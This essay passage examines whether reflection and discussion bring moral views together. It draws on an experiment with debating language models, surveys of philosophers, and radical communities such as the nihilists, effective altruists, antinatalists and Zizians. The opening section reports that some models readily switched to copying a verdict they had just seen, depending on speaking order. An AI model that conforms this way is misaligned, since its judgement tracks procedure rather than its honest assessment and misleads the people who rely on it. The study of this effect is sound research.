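With language models, unlike with people, researchers can come close to repeating a discussion among the same participants with no memory of the first one. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had most divided users of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Three models that companies have since replaced (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated who was to blame, usually in pairs, for up to four rounds.

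The researchers compared two procedures for debates between pairs of models. In one, both models answered at the same time and saw each other's answers before the next round. In the other, they took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude changed in 28.2% and Gemini in 41.2%. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most likely of the three to repeat a verdict it had just seen. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

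With the same models and dilemmas, changing the order of speaking changed the outcome. This is a laboratory version of Carlsmith's worry that the order in which people hear arguments might determine what they conclude. When the researchers told the models to value agreement as much as being right, the models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked whether models that agreed on a verdict had come to agree on values. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The researchers then scored each pair of explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values across the two. Two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, would score 3/7. The average score rose by 30 to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement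 to agreement, and by 6 to 17% in debates where the models never agreed.

This could mean that the models reached a common verdict because they settled on common values, but explanations of the same verdict tend to mention the same values however it was reached. The labels are also rough, since a human judge's choices overlapped with the labelling model's by only 0.53 on the same measure.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen have since added debates with openly available models. DeepSeek-V3.2 held to its verdicts much as GPT-4.1 had, but was not inclined to copy a verdict it had just seen. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its verdict more often than any other model, but its changes had no consistent direction, and it failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31% of its debates, about twice as often as a larger version of the same model.

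The starting views were less fixed than the design suggests. GPT-4.1 found the person telling the story blameless in 78.8% of cases at the start of its debates with Claude and 84.9% at the start of its debates with Gemini, before it had seen either model's answer. The researchers ran each debate only once, so individual outcomes might differ on another run. The experiment is also weak evidence of how large such effects are in people. Social comparison depends on people having friendships and reputations to protect, and a model that repeats the verdict in front of it has neither. The debates do show that agreement can depend on procedure even without those motives, so removing them from people might not make the procedure irrelevant.

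### When discussion brings people together

In the human experiments, the best predictor of how a group's opinions change is the mix of opinions and arguments its members begin with. Like-minded groups converge on a stronger version of what they already thought, which moves them further from groups that started with different views. Members of mixed groups can move closer together, at least when somebody supplies the arguments on both sides and keeps the conversation civil. Dallas differed from Colorado in its mixed groups, briefing papers, moderators and expert panels, so comparing the two does not show how much each contributed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to label each statement in a deliberation by the side it supports, how well the speaker justifies it and whether it adds anything new, and then relates these features to changes in the group's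 opinions.

Quick agreement is weak evidence that a group has reasoned well. Asch's volunteers and GPT-4.1 both readily agreed with others who answered first, and both would probably have agreed just as readily with a different answer. Groups that want to know what their members think should collect private answers before and after the discussion.

Agreement across a divide also seems to need continued contact, since the parties' opinions drifted back after the voters left Dallas. Outside experiments, people who care a lot about morality often choose whom they talk to and keep talking for years, so their situation is more like that of the like-minded groups in Boulder than that of the mixed groups in Dallas.

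## Surveys of philosophers and ethicists

Moral philosophers think about right and wrong for decades, and their job includes reading people who disagree with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, some theorists give special weight to disagreements among people who have reflected systematically on morality. If long reflection reliably led to one morality, or to none, there should be some sign of it in philosophers' opinions.

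### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers run PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and have twice surveyed the profession. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that in 2009 they invited 1,974 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 (47%) replied. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The table gives the percentage of 2020 respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. They could choose more than one, and some gave other answers.

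| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism 62%, antirealism 26% |
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is there free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism 59%; yes, but it is not compatible 19%; no 11% |
| What makes someone the same person over time? | Psychological connections 44%, biological ones 19%, a further fact 15% |
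| Would you survive teletransportation? | No 40%, yes 35% |
| Should you divert the trolley? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should you push the man off the footbridge? | No 56%, yes 22% |

Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, and utilitarianism is its best-known form. Virtue ethics starts instead from the character of a good person.

The surveys show little sign of general erosion. Only 5% of respondents chose error theory when a question offered more detailed views about morality, although Mackie's arguments for it had been in print for over forty years. Full nihilists are presumably rarer. Few philosophers deny free will either.

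The survey gives even less support to the hope that reflection will lead everyone to impartial benevolence. None of the three moral theories attracted more than 37%, and consequentialism came last. Philosophers also disagree about what is good for people. Just over half favoured a list of objective goods, 19% chose getting what one wants, and only 13% chose pleasure or other experiences.

Few philosophers believe in a further fact about personal identity, which might have pleased Parfit. But more philosophers think teletransportation is death than think it is survival, so many may have rejected the further fact without accepting what he thought followed, though the survey did not ask how much they worry about their own futures.

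### Specialists

Philosophers who specialise in ethics have probably thought about it for longer than other philosophers. Among respondents who chose one of the standard answers, 49% of specialists in moral theory favoured deontology, compared with 37% of other philosophers. The specialists were also slightly less willing to push the man in the footbridge dilemma (24% compared with 29%). These results do not fit the idea that reasoning leads people from deontology to utilitarianism. The experiments on thinking time also failed to support that idea.

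Specialists in applied ethics were less likely than others to think it acceptable to eat both meat and animal products (41% versus 55%). This may be a modest case of radical extension, in which people extend a common dislike of cruelty to cover the animals that most people eat.

Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Years of study may have converted some of the specialists, but many probably chose the subject because they already believed, so it is hard to tell how much specialising changed their minds.

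### More agreement about cases than about theories

Two newer surveys of moral philosophers found far more agreement about practical questions. The first, in 2022, recruited 364 philosophers through popular philosophy blogs, and 92% of them worked on some area of ethics. The second invited 136 ethicists from randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

In the first survey, 91% of those who took a side thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy, though only 51% thought so for the last three. In the second, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone condemned slavery. Yet philosophers in both surveys were split over moral theory. This fits the suggestion that people with different basic values often want the same things for now. It also means philosophers may agree more than they think. *What Do Philosophers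 Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports that philosophers' guesses about the results of the 2009 survey were often quite inaccurate.

Shared politics may explain part of the agreement. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one in both surveys. The researcher who ran them argues that this matters little because being conservative did not reliably predict a philosopher's answers, but on some questions it clearly did. Only 11% of the conservatives in the first survey thought abortion should be legal in the first three months, against 91% of the whole group. The 11% is a rough figure because there were few conservatives, but the gap is very large.

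Surveys of bioethicists show a similar effect of religion. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 American bioethicists and found that 87% thought abortion ethically permissible. The bioethicists were more likely than the American public to hold this view, but less likely to approve of paying organ donors. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, describe their own survey of 200 researchers, which probably included more people from outside the United States. In their survey, 60.5% of theists and 10% of atheists denied that abortion is permissible, while 75% of theists and 3.7% of atheists denied that voluntary euthanasia is.

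These researchers read the same journals and know one another's arguments. If reflection had led them to agree regardless of their starting views, religion would not predict their answers so well. The large majorities may therefore depend heavily on who becomes a bioethicist.

### The same people eleven years later

Some philosophers answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020, providing rare evidence of how the same people's opinions change over a decade. The percentages below count only people who chose a single answer. The 2020 form made it easier to choose several, which by itself lowered many shares slightly. The last column corrects for this by comparing each answer's share with the average share for the main answers to the same question.

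| Answer | 2009 | 2020 | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 54.9% | 56.4% | +2.2 |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −0.4 |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −4.0 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +4.4 |
| No free will | 14.8% | 9.5% | −4.0 |
| A further fact about personal identity | 10.7% | 7.7% | −2.7 |
| Do not divert the trolley | 6.2% | 10.7% | +5.9 |

Fewer philosophers accepted consequentialism or denied free will, and more refused to divert the trolley. This counts against the expectation that further thought will lead philosophers towards a radical extension or erosion of human values. But the changes are small, and Bourget and Chalmers take them to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

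The figures don't quite show that, because they record only net changes. If ten consequentialists became deontologists while ten deontologists became consequentialists, twenty people would have changed their minds and the table would show no change. The table does show that those who moved did not mostly move in one direction. The three moral theories were closer in popularity than in 2009, so the group was further from agreeing on one.

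### Does training make judgement steadier?

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training contributes to it, though they disagree about what it consists of. When experiments showed that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's judgements about imaginary cases, some philosophers defended their own intuitions by replying that experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this reply, known as the expertise defence, and notes that it is fairly easy to test.

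In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgments. The order affected professional philosophers about as much as the comparison groups. Some cases concerned the difference between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect, and others concerned harmful acts and omissions, or luck in how an act turns out. The order even changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Someone who thinks she holds a principle on reflection may partly be defending the answer she happened to give first.

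*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015) reports a second study, in which the researchers made some people wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case or different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers were also no less affected than other academics by whether a choice about a deadly disease was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The order in which two cases are presented is a clear example of an off-track influence.

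The 2020 PhilPapers survey also found an order effect. Of the philosophers who would not push the man off the footbridge, 32.9% also refused to divert the trolley if they had read the footbridge question first, compared with 16.5% if they had read it second. Nearly everyone who would push was willing to divert, whatever the order. A person who has just said that it is wrong to kill one to save five probably feels some pressure to say so again. If so, the effect comes partly from trying to be consistent, as philosophers are trained to do.

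Order effects in trolley cases do not make all of philosophers' judgements unstable. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions for order effects, and none was significant after they allowed for the number of tests. Trolley cases may be unusually sensitive to question order because people feel pulled both ways.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) mention that a personality trait, extraversion, may also influence both philosophers and other people. It seems to predict some philosophical intuitions, though they call the evidence limited.

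### Do ethicists behave differently?

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight moral matters, including voting, staying in touch with one's mother, donating blood and organs, replying to students' emails and giving to charity. On some of these, the researchers could compare what people said with direct evidence of what they did. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) reports that ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues but did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any of the eight.

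The clearest gap between belief and conduct concerned meat. According to Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of the ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other fields. The three groups differed much less in what they ate.

In the classroom experiment, by contrast, students who had studied the ethics of meat bought less of it. The two results may not conflict, because the researchers assigned those students to a topic, whereas ethicists choose their career. People who find it hard to live up to their principles might be drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it. A new argument might also change people's behaviour only for a while. The ethicists' survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that a large difference in moral belief can persist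 for years alongside a small difference in conduct. If so, two groups could come to share a moral view without behaving more alike.

### How other people see morality

Although 62% of philosophers are moral realists, the evidence is mixed on whether most other people are. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reviews several dozen studies of whether ordinary people think moral truths are independent of what anyone believes. Most suggest that people treat some moral claims as objective and others as more like opinions. In an influential 2008 study, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found that people tended to treat the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective, but not the permissibility of research on embryonic stem cells.

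In one of Pölzler and Wright's own studies, people chose among a wider range of views, and 87% of their answers to abstract questions and 92% of their answers to concrete ones were non-objectivist. One option was that God's commands make things right or wrong. The researchers counted this view as non-objectivist because it makes morality depend on a mind, but many people who hold it would say they believe in objective morality.

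The older measures have a similar problem. Goodwin and Darley told people that somebody disagreed with them about a moral claim and asked who was mistaken. They counted the answer "It could be that you are mistaken" as a sign of subjectivism. But a person who admits that she may be wrong seems to think the question has a correct answer. Pölzler and Wright themselves doubt that many of the studies measured belief in objectivity.

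If ordinary people are less committed to realism than philosophers, fewer of them would have to give it up in response to Street's dilemma. Such a difference could arise because the arguments for realism are good, or because people who think moral questions have no answers seldom make a career of studying them.

### How far philosophers can stand in for better reasoners

Surveys cannot separate the effects of reflection from those of who stays in the profession. In 2020, 77% of philosophers said they would not enter Nozick's experience machine and 13% said they would. Mulgan remarks that some undergraduates find the case unconvincing, and if those students are less likely to become philosophers, the 2020 result partly reflects who stayed. To find out how much philosophy changes people, researchers would have to survey them before their first course and repeatedly afterwards, including those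 who gave it up.

The philosophers surveyed have a lot in common. About 80% of respondents in 2020 described themselves as analytic philosophers, more than half worked in the United States and about one in five was a woman. Correcting for gender and specialism changed few of the results by more than three percentage points, but no correction can show what people who never became philosophers think. The philosophers' agreement may therefore partly reflect their shared background and reading.

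Philosophers' disagreement may be exaggerated too. They usually make their reputations by finding mistakes in other people's theories or defending new ones, and an article concluding that the standard view is correct is harder to publish. So the profession could keep producing rival moral theories even if one of them had the better arguments. These incentives would not explain why philosophers agree so much about same-sex marriage, but an unusual view on that subject may do a philosopher more harm than good.

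All of these philosophers and ethicists also have human brains. The order effects suggest that some of their disagreements depend on accidents that a better reasoner might avoid, and Moorhouse and MacAskill would say that a few decades is far too short to tell where reflection leads. The surveys are much better evidence against the bolder claim that anyone who thinks carefully about ethics for a working life will end up a utilitarian or a nihilist, since most of these philosophers have become neither.

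## Communities that reasoned their way to radical conclusions

Some communities have adopted a moral principle and tried to live by whatever it implied. Four of them alarmed many of their contemporaries: the Russian nihilists of the 1860s, effective altruists, antinatalists, and a small group that journalists call the Zizians. Some of their members gave away much of what they earned, and a few killed people or stand accused of it. Quakers in colonial Pennsylvania argued against slavery, and Jeremy Bentham in England argued against punishing homosexuality. Both positions seemed outrageous at the time, but most people in Western countries now think they were right.

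### The Russian nihilists

Ivan Turgenev's novel *Fathers and Sons* (1862) made the word "nihilist" famous, and one of its characters defines a nihilist as a person who bows to no authority and takes no principle on faith. In 1860s Russia, the word did not mean someone who thinks nothing has value. Russian nihilists rejected the church, the tsar's authority and the traditional family, but most of them believed strongly in science and wanted to improve ordinary people's lives.

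Their leading thinker was Nikolai Chernyshevsky, a priest's son who became a radical journalist. In *The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy* (1860), he argued that humans are entirely part of nature, with no separate soul, and that people always do what they expect to please them most. On this view, a woman who sits up all night with a sick friend does so because she would feel worse if she went home. This is close to a debunking argument against self-sacrifice, but Chernyshevsky still defended morality. He argued that "good" means whatever benefits people, and that the interests of humanity outrank those of any nation or class. He concluded that sensible people will find their own happiness in working for everyone's, a view that became known as rational egoism.

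The last step is the weakest, because some people may get more pleasure from exploiting others than from helping them. Sidgwick saw the same problem and admitted that he could not reconcile a person's own good with everyone's.

In *What Is to Be Done?* (1863), a novel he wrote in prison, Chernyshevsky showed how rational egoists might live. A medical student marries Vera Pavlovna to free her from her mother, who wants to marry her off for money. Vera starts a sewing cooperative whose workers share the profits. When she falls in love with her husband's best friend, her husband fakes his suicide so that she can marry again, and insists that he is only pursuing his own advantage. Another character, Rakhmetov, trains himself for revolution and sleeps on nails to see whether he can bear it.

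Young readers imitated the book by setting up communes and cooperatives, and men married women they hardly knew so that the women could leave home and study. Most of these readers never hurt anyone, but a few turned to violence. In 1866 Dmitry Karakozov, who belonged to a Moscow circle that admired Chernyshevsky, shot at Tsar Alexander II and missed. In 1869 Sergei Nechaev wrote the *Catechism of a Revolutionary*, perhaps with help from the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin. It declares that whatever helps the revolution is moral and whatever hinders it is immoral, and that a revolutionary should treat less committed comrades as resources to use up. That November, Nechaev and four followers murdered Ivan Ivanov, a student who had quarrelled with him. A Moscow court convicted Nechaev in 1873, and he died in prison.

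Chernyshevsky held that the only test of an action is its usefulness for human happiness, including the happiness of the person acting. Ivanov's murder plainly fails that test. Nechaev kept usefulness as the only test, but replaced happiness with the success of a revolution that he expected to lead.

Argument was also only part of what moved these people. The government closed St Petersburg University after student protests in 1861, censors prevented open political debate, and a court sent Chernyshevsky to Siberia on flimsy evidence. Radicals who could not argue in public met in secret, where claims were hard to check. Nechaev told his recruits that they belonged to a vast network run by a central committee, which did not exist. Bakunin broke with him in 1870, and when the trial of his followers made the *Catechism* public, many young radicals were disgusted. Some of them, who had read much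 the same books as Nechaev's recruits, formed a new circle around Nikolai Chaikovsky that deliberately avoided deceit and commands from above. The rejection of violence did not last, and in 1881 members of a later group, the People's Will, assassinated the tsar.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good and then do it. Its best-known argument comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). If you see a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer's principle is that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. Children far away also die for lack of food or medicine, and Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference. So people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they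 do, perhaps until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, which is demanding but much less than Singer's principle requires. Thousands of people have pledged, and many give to charities that distribute malaria nets. Others have campaigned against battery cages for hens, and some have given a kidney to a stranger.

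Some effective altruists then reasoned that if distance in space doesn't matter morally, distance in time may not either. Longtermists think that improving the far future should be one of our main priorities, or the main one. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years, it could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 100 million lives on average, far more than any charity saves by handing out bed nets. But nobody can measure a change in risk that small, and the calculation assumes that failing to create a life is as bad as losing one, which many people deny.

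Reasoning of this kind can also remove species as a limit on moral concern. Bentham thought that what matters is whether a creature can suffer. By one common estimate, 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If an insect mattered only a millionth as much as a human, insects together would matter as much as 10<sup>13</sup> humans, more than a thousand times the present population. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on the subject, argued that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature because most wild animals die soon after birth. Someone who accepted this might welcome the destruction of a rainforest. Effective altruists who work on the problem have mostly funded research instead, partly because nobody knows whether insects feel anything or how to help them without making things worse.

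These arguments have made the movement's members more radical, but they have not made them agree. Someone who accepts every argument may put insects or future people first, while someone who accepts only the first will keep buying malaria nets.

Sam Bankman-Fried took another principle, maximizing expected value, to an extreme. When he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacAskill told him that he could do a great deal of good by earning a lot of money and giving it away. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of the movement's largest donors. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and everything of value on it, and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Bankman-Fried said he would play if the second Earth really added as much value as the first. When Cowen objected that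 repeated bets would end in nothing, he replied that they might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

If the Earth is worth 1 at the start, the bets work out as follows:

| Bets taken | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | About 6 in 10<sup>30</sup> | About 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 7.2 |

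Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who cares only about expected value should keep betting, even though she will almost certainly lose everything. This conclusion depends on a view about risk as well as on impartial benevolence. Someone who thinks each doubling adds only as much value as the one before would never stake everything, and at these odds she would do best to stake 2% of what she had each time. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally may still think each extra planet of happy people adds less value than the first.

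FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, including defrauding customers whose deposits had gone to his trading firm, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The jury did not have to decide whether philosophy played a part. Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm and pleaded guilty, testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit his utilitarian outlook. But after the collapse he told a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. People commit similar frauds without any moral theory, and he was in his twenties for most of this time, controlled billions of dollars, and had little supervision from anyone outside a small circle of friends and colleagues.

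Effective altruists had criticised this kind of reasoning before FTX failed. In 2022 the movement ran a contest with cash prizes for the best criticisms of effective altruism. Two months before the collapse Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned that trying to maximise any one thing is dangerous, because nobody can be sure it is the right thing to maximise. He thought moderation and ordinary decency saved most effective altruists from disaster. MacAskill said afterwards that the movement's own writings had rejected doing harm for the greater good. Despite those writings, its leaders had praised Bankman-Fried in public and taken his money.

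### Antinatalism and efilism

Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children. The South African philosopher David Benatar gave the position its best-known defence in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He starts from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
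| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone whose life is delightful apart from one pinprick, and that people should therefore stop having children and let humanity die out.

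The asymmetry explains why most people think a couple should avoid having a child who would suffer terribly, but don't think couples must have children whenever those children would be happy. Critics reply that it applies two standards. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to benefit from it, the absence of pleasure can be bad when nobody exists to miss it. Benatar can say his asymmetry fits our judgements about having children better than a symmetrical view does, but other explanations fit them too. For example, we may have duties not to harm people but no duty to create people to benefit.

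Benatar also uses a debunking argument. Most people say that their lives are good, but psychologists have found that people remember pleasant things more easily than unpleasant ones, adapt to misfortune, and judge their lives by comparison with other people's. He adds that natural selection would favour creatures who thought life worth having whether or not it was. These are fair reasons to doubt cheerful reports, but they don't show that life is bad, and depressed people's judgements may also have causes unrelated to whether they are true.

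Benatar places two limits on his conclusion. He thinks a life that was not worth starting may still be worth continuing, because someone who already exists has an interest in going on living. He also thinks that killing people wrongs them, so he wants humanity to end only through people choosing not to have children.

Efilists drop the first limit and sometimes the second. Their name comes from "life" spelled backwards, and the movement grew out of videos that the American Gary Mosher posted online. They extend Benatar's conclusion to all creatures that can suffer, and many say they would press a button that painlessly ended all life. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart had argued that negative utilitarianism must be wrong because it would require a ruler with this power to use it.

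On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Four other people were injured, and investigators believed Bartkus was the only person killed (Hernandez 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*). According to ASIS International, the FBI described his writings as nihilistic and antinatalist, and said he objected to procreation because it exposes more people to suffering and death. Prosecutors also mentioned "pro-mortalism", the view that it is best not to exist (U.S. Department of Justice, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*).

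Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, 32, with supplying chemicals for the bomb. They alleged that he and the bomber had met in online antinatalist forums and bonded over a belief that people shouldn't exist, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025). Park died in federal custody weeks after his arrest (Weber and Richer, 2025, *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies*). Because both men are dead, the case against them will not be tested at trial.

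Bartkus's bombing does not follow from antinatalist premises. Efilists imagine a painless end to all life, whereas a bomb causes pain and leaves almost everyone alive. Benatar's principles forbid the attack because it threatened people who already existed. Moderators of Reddit's main antinatalist forum condemned it. Something besides the argument must explain why Bartkus did it and other antinatalists did not. News reports described a website, apparently his, that mentioned the recent death of a close friend, and despair may also have drawn him to the philosophy.

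### The Zizians

The people journalists call Zizians came from the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think more clearly. The name comes from Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. LaSota's lawyers say in court filings that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

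LaSota wrote as a vegan who thought animals mattered as much as people and an anarchist who thought advanced technology could transform the world for better or worse. On her premises, most people take part in mass killing by eating meat, so ordinary laws and manners have little moral authority. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* calls the resulting ideology "vegan Sith", a name its followers took from the villains of *Star Wars*.

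The next step used timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed for cases where other people can predict your decisions. Suppose a blackmailer can tell in advance whether you will pay. If you are the kind of person who never pays, he has no reason to threaten you, so it is better to be that kind of person. LaSota concluded in blog posts that a person should never give in to a threat and should fight back whatever the consequences.

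That lesson holds only if the person making the threat can predict the response. A landlord who sues for unpaid rent does not know his tenants' decision theory, so their willingness to fight to the death will not deter him. Other rationalists have similarly argued that following the theory would seldom lead ordinary people to do anything unusual, since most already keep promises and stand up to bullies.

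News organisations have linked the group to six deaths. Two of the dead were themselves associates of the group, and prosecutors have accused other associates of involvement in the remaining four. The cases are at different stages:

- *The attack on Curtis Lind.* According to Courthouse News, prosecutors claim that three tenants who faced eviction attacked Lind, their landlord, in Vallejo, California, in 2022. Lind shot one of them dead and survived. In April 2025 a judge suspended proceedings against one of the two surviving defendants, as Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reported.
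- *The killing of Lind.* Someone stabbed Lind to death in January 2025, before he could testify. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murder and allege that he wanted to stop Lind giving evidence, according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025).
- *The killing of Richard and Rita Zajko.* Someone shot the couple in their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle, who had denied any involvement. ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) quotes the district attorney as saying that she did not act alone and that "We don't have a smoking gun."
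- *The killing of David Maland.* Maland, a Border Patrol agent, died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025, along with a German associate of the group. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont*, prosecutors allege that Teresa Youngblut opened fire without warning. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that lawyers were still exchanging evidence in late September and that the judge had set another hearing for 23 November.

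None of the charges against LaSota that ABC News listed in June 2026 is for a killing. Most concern trespassing, guns and drugs. Two earlier charges, from the weeks after the Zajkos' deaths, are for disorderly conduct and obstructing the homicide investigation. She plans to represent herself in the federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

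These cases do not yet show that LaSota's ideas caused anyone to kill. The alleged motives in the two attacks on Lind, to avoid eviction and to silence a witness, are common in ordinary crimes. But the ideas may have made the violence seem more acceptable. According to the newsletter The Ruffian, Snyder had never met LaSota but had read her blog.

The associates' circumstances also matter. *Two Violent Years on the Trail of the Zizians* (Ratliff, 2025) describes technically gifted young people who set out to save the world. Several lived in trucks on Lind's land and had little contact with people who might have talked them out of their ideas. Michelle Zajko was estranged from her parents, according to prosecutors. Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence two months before the killings they are accused of, so personal loyalty may have mattered as much as doctrine.

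In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups within it that came to hold very strange beliefs. Brennan thinks that groups do better when they write papers, learn to program or build something, and worse when they spend long hours discussing psychology and their own relationships. A mistake in a program shows up quickly when the program fails, but a wrong theory about a friend's hidden motives may last for years. Brennan has also suggested that the community attracts people who distrust authority and like to work things out for themselves. Such people are more likely to find neglected truths and to accept strange falsehoods.

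Most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians. Six strange groups are few for a community that thousands of people have passed through, but the count includes only groups Brennan knows about, and nobody knows how many people in other communities of the same size and age have drifted as far.

### Quakers and slavery

In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their local Quaker meeting a protest against slavery. They argued mainly from the Golden Rule, asking whether their fellow Quakers would be willing to be slaves for life. They also argued that buying stolen people was no better than stealing them. The local meeting found the matter too weighty and passed it to a higher meeting, which passed it to the Yearly Meeting, the highest body in the region. The Yearly Meeting declined to decide.

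Many leading Quakers owned slaves, and for decades the meetings silenced critics more than they answered them. In 1738 they disowned Benjamin Lay, who had burst a bladder of red juice over slave-owners at a meeting to symbolize their guilt. John Woolman, a tailor and shopkeeper, had more success by visiting slave-owning Quakers and talking with them privately at home. He insisted on paying their slaves for any work they did for him.

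Quaker meetings make decisions without voting. A clerk waits until members seem to agree and then records the decision, so a determined minority can delay a change for years. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting agreed to bar members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and sent Woolman and others to urge owners to free the people they held. In 1776, 88 years after the Germantown protest, it decided to disown members who refused. British Quakers made up nine of the twelve founders of the committee that campaigned against the slave trade from 1787.

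Here too, factors other than argument mattered. The French and Indian War forced many pacifist Quakers out of Pennsylvania's government in the 1750s, and reformers who wanted a stricter and purer community gained influence. The historian Jean Soderlund found that local meetings moved at different speeds, depending partly on how much their members relied on slave labour. Group polarisation, in which like-minded people make one another more extreme, may also have helped, since Quakers who opposed slavery spent much of their time together. This process can lead a group to good conclusions as well as bad ones.

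The Quakers' slowness did terrible harm, because people remained enslaved while the meetings waited for agreement. But it also meant that abolitionists had to persuade people who had strong reasons to disagree, which neither Nechaev nor LaSota had to do.

### Bentham on homosexuality

Bentham wrote an essay on sex between men around 1785, when English law punished it with death. He started from the principle that an act should be a crime only if it does more harm than good. Two consenting men gain pleasure from sex, so he looked for a harm that might outweigh the pleasure. He considered whether it weakened men, reduced the population or led husbands to neglect their wives, and found no good evidence for any of these. He added that if the need for children justified burning such men, there would be an even stronger case for burning monks, who were celibate.

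Bentham then argued that people wanted the punishment anyway because they mistook their disgust at the act for a reason, and because some religious people were suspicious of pleasure in general. This debunking argument resembles the one about incest that Paxton and colleagues tested. It left the law's defenders without support for their belief, while the act's harmlessness gave Bentham a separate reason to think they were wrong.

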